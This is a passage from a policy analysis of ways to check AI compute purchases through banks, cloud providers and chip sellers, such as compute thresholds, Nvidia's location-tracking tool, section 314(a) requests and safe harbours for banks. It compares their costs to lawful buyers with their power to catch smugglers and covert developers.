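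Buyers could also turn to Chinese chips, but a red flag should give them less reason to switch than the 2025 framework did, because it would restrict supply much less. Patel and colleagues rejected the argument that Huawei and China could use even that framework to gain influence abroad.

If lawful buyers moved to other payment channels, banks would also no longer see their purchases. A covert developer who left the banking system would then be harder to notice, because honest companies would be leaving too. Nobody has measured how many compute buyers already pay outside the banking system, so governments would have no baseline for tracking this shift.

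## Designs that would lower the cost

A broad red flag is expensive because it matches thousands of small buyers, and banks must judge purchases they know little about. A government could instead check only very large purchases, leave the checks to companies that know the product, ask banks about named suspects, protect banks that keep a customer after a review, or combine these measures.

### Checking only very large purchases

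The best-known proposal for a high threshold applies to cloud companies, not banks. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require these companies to check any customer who uses about as much compute as was used to train OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so a customer that large could easily afford the paperwork.

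The threshold is a number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that a chip performs. A cloud company can estimate it from its own records, using a formula in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026):

compute = peak speed × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

A startup that rents 64 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for a year would use about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, if each chip can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the startup would reach a tenth of a threshold set at that level. Reaching the threshold in a year would take 640 chips and cost about $38 million, at $6.75 an hour per chip.

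Egan and Heim expected very few customers to be near the compute threshold, because most use far less and frontier developers use more. The cloud company would get a warning when a customer reached 50% of the threshold and another at 80%. A customer who reached 100% without passing the checks would lose access.

The checks would cover the customer's directors, owners and stated purpose, and anyone it sublets the compute to. The cloud company would report a customer to the government only if it fitted a high-risk profile, for example because nobody could tell where its money came from.

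In 2023 this threshold would have covered only a handful of models. Developers have used much more compute since, so it would now cover some fairly ordinary AI companies. Egan and Heim anticipated this and wanted the government to review the threshold regularly. They also noted that the government might have to lower it if developers learned to train dangerous models with less compute.

BIS tried a similar idea for chip sales in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) introduced the rule and several licence exceptions. One exception let a buyer in most of the world receive chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of up to 26.9 million a year without a licence. That is about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100s or 750 of its newer B200s. Because BIS counted everything a buyer received in a year,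 a buyer could not get around the limit by splitting an order, but might have done so by setting up shell companies.

Nvidia opposed the whole rule and called it a "200+ page regulatory morass", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden's new AI restrictions as 'misguided'*. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, including some of the licence exceptions. So there is no record of how many buyers the exception would have spared or how many would have abused it.

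The Commerce Department drafted another global chip rule in early 2026, with a lighter tier for orders of fewer than 1,000 GB300s. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, this would probably not help small companies and research institutions much, because the lighter tier was likely to be a licence exception that still required detailed customer checks. The department withdrew the draft in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The Fudan objection applies to any threshold, since an exemption saves a small buyer little work if proving eligibility takes as much work as the full check.

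The three thresholds are surprisingly close in money. (The chip prices assume $50,000 each, as before.)

| Threshold | Limit | Rough cost of reaching it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | GPT-4's training compute | $38 million in rent | Never adopted |
| AI Diffusion Rule exception | 26.9 million TPP a year | $37 million of B200s | Never enforced, now rescinded |
| 2026 draft rule | 1,000 GB300s | $50 million | Withdrawn |

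Banks can't count FLOP or TPP, but they can total a customer's payments, so FinCEN could ask them to look only at customers who pay AI hardware sellers and cloud companies more than $30 million in twelve months. The twelve-person server company, the university laboratory and the African provider with a $20 million order would all fall below that threshold.

In the earlier illustration, checking only the 500 largest buyers cut the number of lawful matches from about 5,000 to about 25. Large buyers lose more when a payment is late, so suppose each suffers $90,000 of harm, ten times the average. The total would be $2.25 million a year, compared with $45 million for the broad list.

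But a dollar threshold misses smugglers who place small orders and covert developers who spread their purchases across several banks, each of which sees only part of the total. Egan and Heim expected cloud customers to split their use among providers in the same way. They wanted cloud companies to share information to catch this, but warned that antitrust law might restrict what competitors can tell each other.

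They also hoped that a new US register of company owners, due to start in January 2024, would make shell companies less of a problem. But in August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to it, as Morrison Foerster explains. Banks still ask new business customers who their owners are, but the government no longer collects that information for American companies in one place.

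### Leaving the checks to sellers and cloud companies

A server seller can afford the same check much more easily than a bank can. If the twelve-person company buys $3 million of servers and the seller keeps 10%, the seller earns $300,000. A $5,000 check would take less than 2% of that, but it would use up everything the bank earns from the company in a year.

The seller also knows what it is selling, and a cloud company knows even more. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) write in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies already collect at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. That is probably enough to measure how much compute a customer has used and to tell a large training run from inference (running a finished model).

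Without access to a customer's code and data, though, cloud companies can't verify what data went into a model or whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities. Egan and Heim were also less sure that a cloud company could always tell training from inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that such methods become less accurate when a customer spreads a training run over several providers.

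Microsoft had already proposed customer checks for advanced AI when Egan and Heim wrote their paper. Large cloud companies can absorb the cost of such checks, so their support is weak evidence that smaller ones could. Heim and colleagues expected little effect on competition, because their scheme would cover only workloads that cost tens of millions of dollars or more. They worried more that customers would move to countries with weaker oversight.

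The US Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule in January 2024 (reproduced by Justia, 2024). It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer who opened or kept an account, and to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, whose members are mostly small and medium-sized businesses such as web hosts and data centres, filed a long submission against the rule (i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024)). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, agreed that foreign hackers shouldn't be able to exploit American clouds, but argued that the proposed methods wouldn't work (ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024)). *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing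 non-model gains* (2026) cites ITIF for the objection that customer checks conflict with other rules, such as privacy rules.

*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the American identity requirement as proposed and not enacted. The entry relies on a copy from March 2025, but the department doesn't appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn the rule since. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is therefore too generous in treating the requirement as a working precedent.

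Egan and Heim suggested a compromise, with a light identity check for everyone and a thorough one only above the threshold. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* makes a narrower proposal, under which cloud companies would report each customer's compute use to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. The government could limit this to heavy users in high-risk places. That limit would leave almost every startup and researcher alone, but it would miss heavy users in countries nobody considers risky, where a careful covert developer might choose to operate.

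Nvidia is starting to do some checking of its own. On November 30, 2026, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to the Senate about export controls, the company said that small cloud providers outside the United States would have to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products so that BIS can audit them, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

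This is a fairly direct way to detect diversion, because Nvidia can check whether chips ended up in China, while a bank has to guess from a payment whether they might. But the tool doesn't show who is renting the chips, or therefore whether a data centre in Malaysia serves Chinese customers. It also wouldn't help against a covert developer whose chips are where it said they would be.

In August 2025 Nvidia said its chips should not have kill switches or backdoors, because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). A tool that only reports a chip's location doesn't need a way to switch the chip off.

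The burden still falls on small foreign providers, who were already the most exposed to a compute red flag. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He worried that the November export rule, which Nvidia has promised to carry out, could end up "vilifying an entire region". But he said his company would happily use the location tool if it helped customers get approval.

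Those customers could also show location reports to each new bank that questions them. A recent report that the last 400 chips are still in Cape Town would not be conclusive, but a bank analyst with no knowledge of chips could understand it.

One weakness of moving the checks to sellers is that a seller has a strong reason to accept a weak explanation, since it earns $300,000 if it believes the customer and nothing if it doesn't. A bank has far less to gain from approving a smuggler. Penalties for sellers and outside audits reduce this problem, but banks remain useful as a second source of information about a buyer who is already under suspicion.

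### Asking banks about named suspects

Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, investigators can already ask FinCEN to send banks a list of names. The banks have two weeks to search their accounts and recent transactions, and they reply only if they find a match. Investigators then need a subpoena or similar order to get the records.

If the government sent out 50 names a year in connection with AI compute, at most 50 buyers would be affected, instead of 5,000. Banks' software would do most of the searching, and no analyst would have to decide whether a startup's need for servers was plausible. A match doesn't oblige the bank to close the account, although a cautious bank might.

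Investigators may use section 314(a) only for people whom they reasonably suspect, on credible evidence, of terrorism or money laundering. Many chip smugglers would probably qualify, because they move the proceeds of a crime. A covert developer who pays for servers with investors' money might not, so Congress would have to extend the law if an international agreement banned such projects.

The bigger limitation is that somebody has to suspect the buyer first. The cloud audits, Nvidia's location checks or an employee could raise that suspicion. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a rule for paying whistleblowers up to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, according to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026). The rule would cover laws including the Bank Secrecy Act and the main sanctions statute, but not the Export Control Reform Act, on which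 BIS bases its chip rules. Adding that law would impose no costs on lawful buyers.

Banks can also share information about a suspect with each other. Section 314(b) of the same act protects them from lawsuits when the information concerns possible money laundering. FinCEN clarified in June 2026 that suspicion of fraud alone is enough to qualify, and that banks may share information about attempted as well as completed transactions. Sharing could reveal a smuggler who had divided its payments among four banks. It could also spread a false suspicion to all four, so the server company might lose access to every local bank because of one analyst's mistake.

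If investigators know roughly where to look but have no names, FinCEN can issue a geographic targeting order, which makes businesses in one area report extra information for a limited time. One such order requires money-transfer and similar businesses near the Mexican border to report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000. Morrison Foerster reports that FinCEN's September 2026 renewal dropped the counties in California and Arizona and narrowed the rest from whole counties to particular zip codes. The order ends on March 1, 2027 unless FinCEN renews it again.

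A similar order for AI compute might cover large payments to a few distributors that smugglers are known to use. It would produce a record of who bought what without asking a bank to call anyone suspicious. Unlike FATF's warning about charities, the order would also have an end date, so FinCEN would have to decide every six months whether the reports were worth collecting.

Critics of mass reporting, such as Anthony of the Cato Institute, should find named requests easier to accept. Law enforcement agencies would probably object to replacing ordinary reports with these requests, because the agencies would lose the archive of reports.

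### Protecting banks that keep a customer

The government could reduce the fear that causes much overcompliance by promising not to penalise a bank that asked a short list of questions, got reasonable answers and wrote them down, unless the bank actually knew of a crime.

Under the keep-or-drop formula, this could persuade a bank to keep an account. In an earlier example, a red flag raised the expected penalty for keeping the server company to $5,000, so the bank lost $1,000 a year. If the promise cut the expected penalty to $1,000 and the written review cost an extra $500, the bank would instead gain $2,500.

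The promise of protection does nothing if reviewing an account costs the bank more than the account brings in. The protection therefore has to come with a list of documents that an ordinary analyst can check in an hour or two, such as the server order, the data centre contract and evidence that the company pays staff.

FinCEN couldn't make this promise alone, because BIS can still treat some unresolved red flags as knowledge of a violation. An export licence can clear such a flag, but an American startup buying servers for domestic use doesn't need a licence, so it won't have one. BIS would have to agree that a completed review can also clear the flag.

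Given the EagleBank case, prosecutors could reasonably fear that a corrupt or greedy bank would use the paperwork to protect itself. Senior executives at EagleBank repeatedly overruled compliance staff who wanted to close the accounts of favoured clients involved in a cheque fraud, and in June 2026 the bank agreed to pay about $9.7 million, according to Gibson Dunn. The protection should therefore apply only if the person who approves the review doesn't profit from the account. The banker who knows the customer best couldn't approve the review under this rule, but could still supply the evidence.

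Banks would also need to hear which reports were useful. FinCEN could give compute reports their own tag and publish each year how many led to an investigation. If banks filed 200 a year and investigators followed up on 4%, as in the earlier estimate, there would be only eight cases, too few for banks to learn much from the percentage. They would learn more from short, anonymous accounts of real cases, especially those of companies that looked suspicious but turned out to be honest.

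Customers could supply some of the feedback, since a bank may discuss its concerns with them as long as it doesn't reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report. A startup that knows its payment is late because a contract is missing can send the contract the same day.

### Whether banking policy would support restraint

Official policy has mostly moved in this direction since February 2025, when FATF changed Recommendation 1, its standard on matching controls to risk. FATF replaced the word "commensurate" with "proportionate", told countries to encourage simpler checks where the risk is low, and asked supervisors to pay attention to overcompliance. These changes help low-risk customers most, but a compute red flag would mark the customers who match it as higher-risk. A cautious bank could therefore follow the new standard and still run extra checks on all of them.

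The US "fair banking" order of August 2025 does more for a lawful company that loses its account. In it, President Trump told bank regulators to find and punish banks that restrict services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs or "lawful business activity". Renting out AI servers is a lawful business, so a bank that refused every small company in the industry would risk punishment. Gibson Dunn notes that federal prosecutors reportedly subpoenaed several of the largest banks in June 2026 about customers they had dropped for political reasons.

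In the formula, the order adds a cost to dropping a customer. If a bank expected closing the server company's account to cost it $3,000 on average in penalties and legal fees, it would keep the account even at a loss of up to $3,000 a year. But the order can't do much about slow payments, which are probably the more common harm. It would also do little for a data centre in Nigeria whose payment gets stuck at a correspondent bank. And a bank could say it closed an account because of smuggling risk rather than the customer's industry, which would be hard to disprove.

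Protecting banks that document their reviews could undercut the October 2025 guidance, which freed banks from documenting a decision not to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). If the protection is valuable, examiners may come to expect the form from every bank, and an optional form would become another requirement. FinCEN would have to tell examiners clearly that a missing form is not evidence of a deficient review.

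The most useful reform would be the one FinCEN proposed in April 2026. If a bank had a proper anti-money-laundering programme, regulators could generally take action over how the bank ran it only for "significant or systemic" failures. They would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before a major action. FinCEN wrote that it doesn't want regulators to second-guess a bank's reasonable conclusions about particular risks, which is close to the protection described above. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July that would place less emphasis on "isolated" shortcomings (Campbell (2026), in *Fed proposal calls for higher threshold for BSA/AML citation*).

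One wrongly cleared server company would almost certainly count as an isolated mistake under these rules. But the rules are only proposals, and they concern anti-money-laundering programmes, so they wouldn't limit what BIS can do about export violations. Banks also watch what regulators do. In March 2026, FinCEN fined the brokerage Canaccord Genuity $80 million, partly for missing red flags it was well placed to see. That was a record for a brokerage until August, when FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million. Both cases involved wilful violations, not honest mistakes, but bankers gave that distinction little weight after the HSBC and BNP Paribas penalties.

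The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many smaller banks, welcomed FinCEN's November proposal on customer checks because it would give banks more freedom to concentrate on the greatest threats to the financial system and national security (FDIC (2026)). A bank could use that freedom to spend less time on small technology companies, but it could just as easily spend more if the government called AI chips one of the greatest threats.

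The United States also faces international pressure for stricter controls. *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel 2026) reports that FATF and two other bodies have found the country falling short on money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing (paying for the spread of weapons of mass destruction). Proliferation financing is close to export control, so a new list about sensitive technology would be a convenient way for the government to show that it had responded.

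The government is also still willing to publish red-flag lists that could affect a very large number of people. In June 2026, in the middle of these reforms, FinCEN issued an advisory about people who work in the United States without authorisation. Millions of people do this, and they get paid, rent homes and send money to relatives in much the same ways as millions of legal workers. A match is more likely to be correct than one for covert developers, because unauthorised workers are far more common. But the lawful people who could be flagged by mistake also far outnumber the companies that buy AI servers.

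The advisory suggests that the 2026 reforms might not keep a compute list narrow. The reforms would change how regulators judge a bank's programme, but they wouldn't stop FinCEN from choosing a broad target or require it to estimate beforehand how many lawful customers a new list would match.
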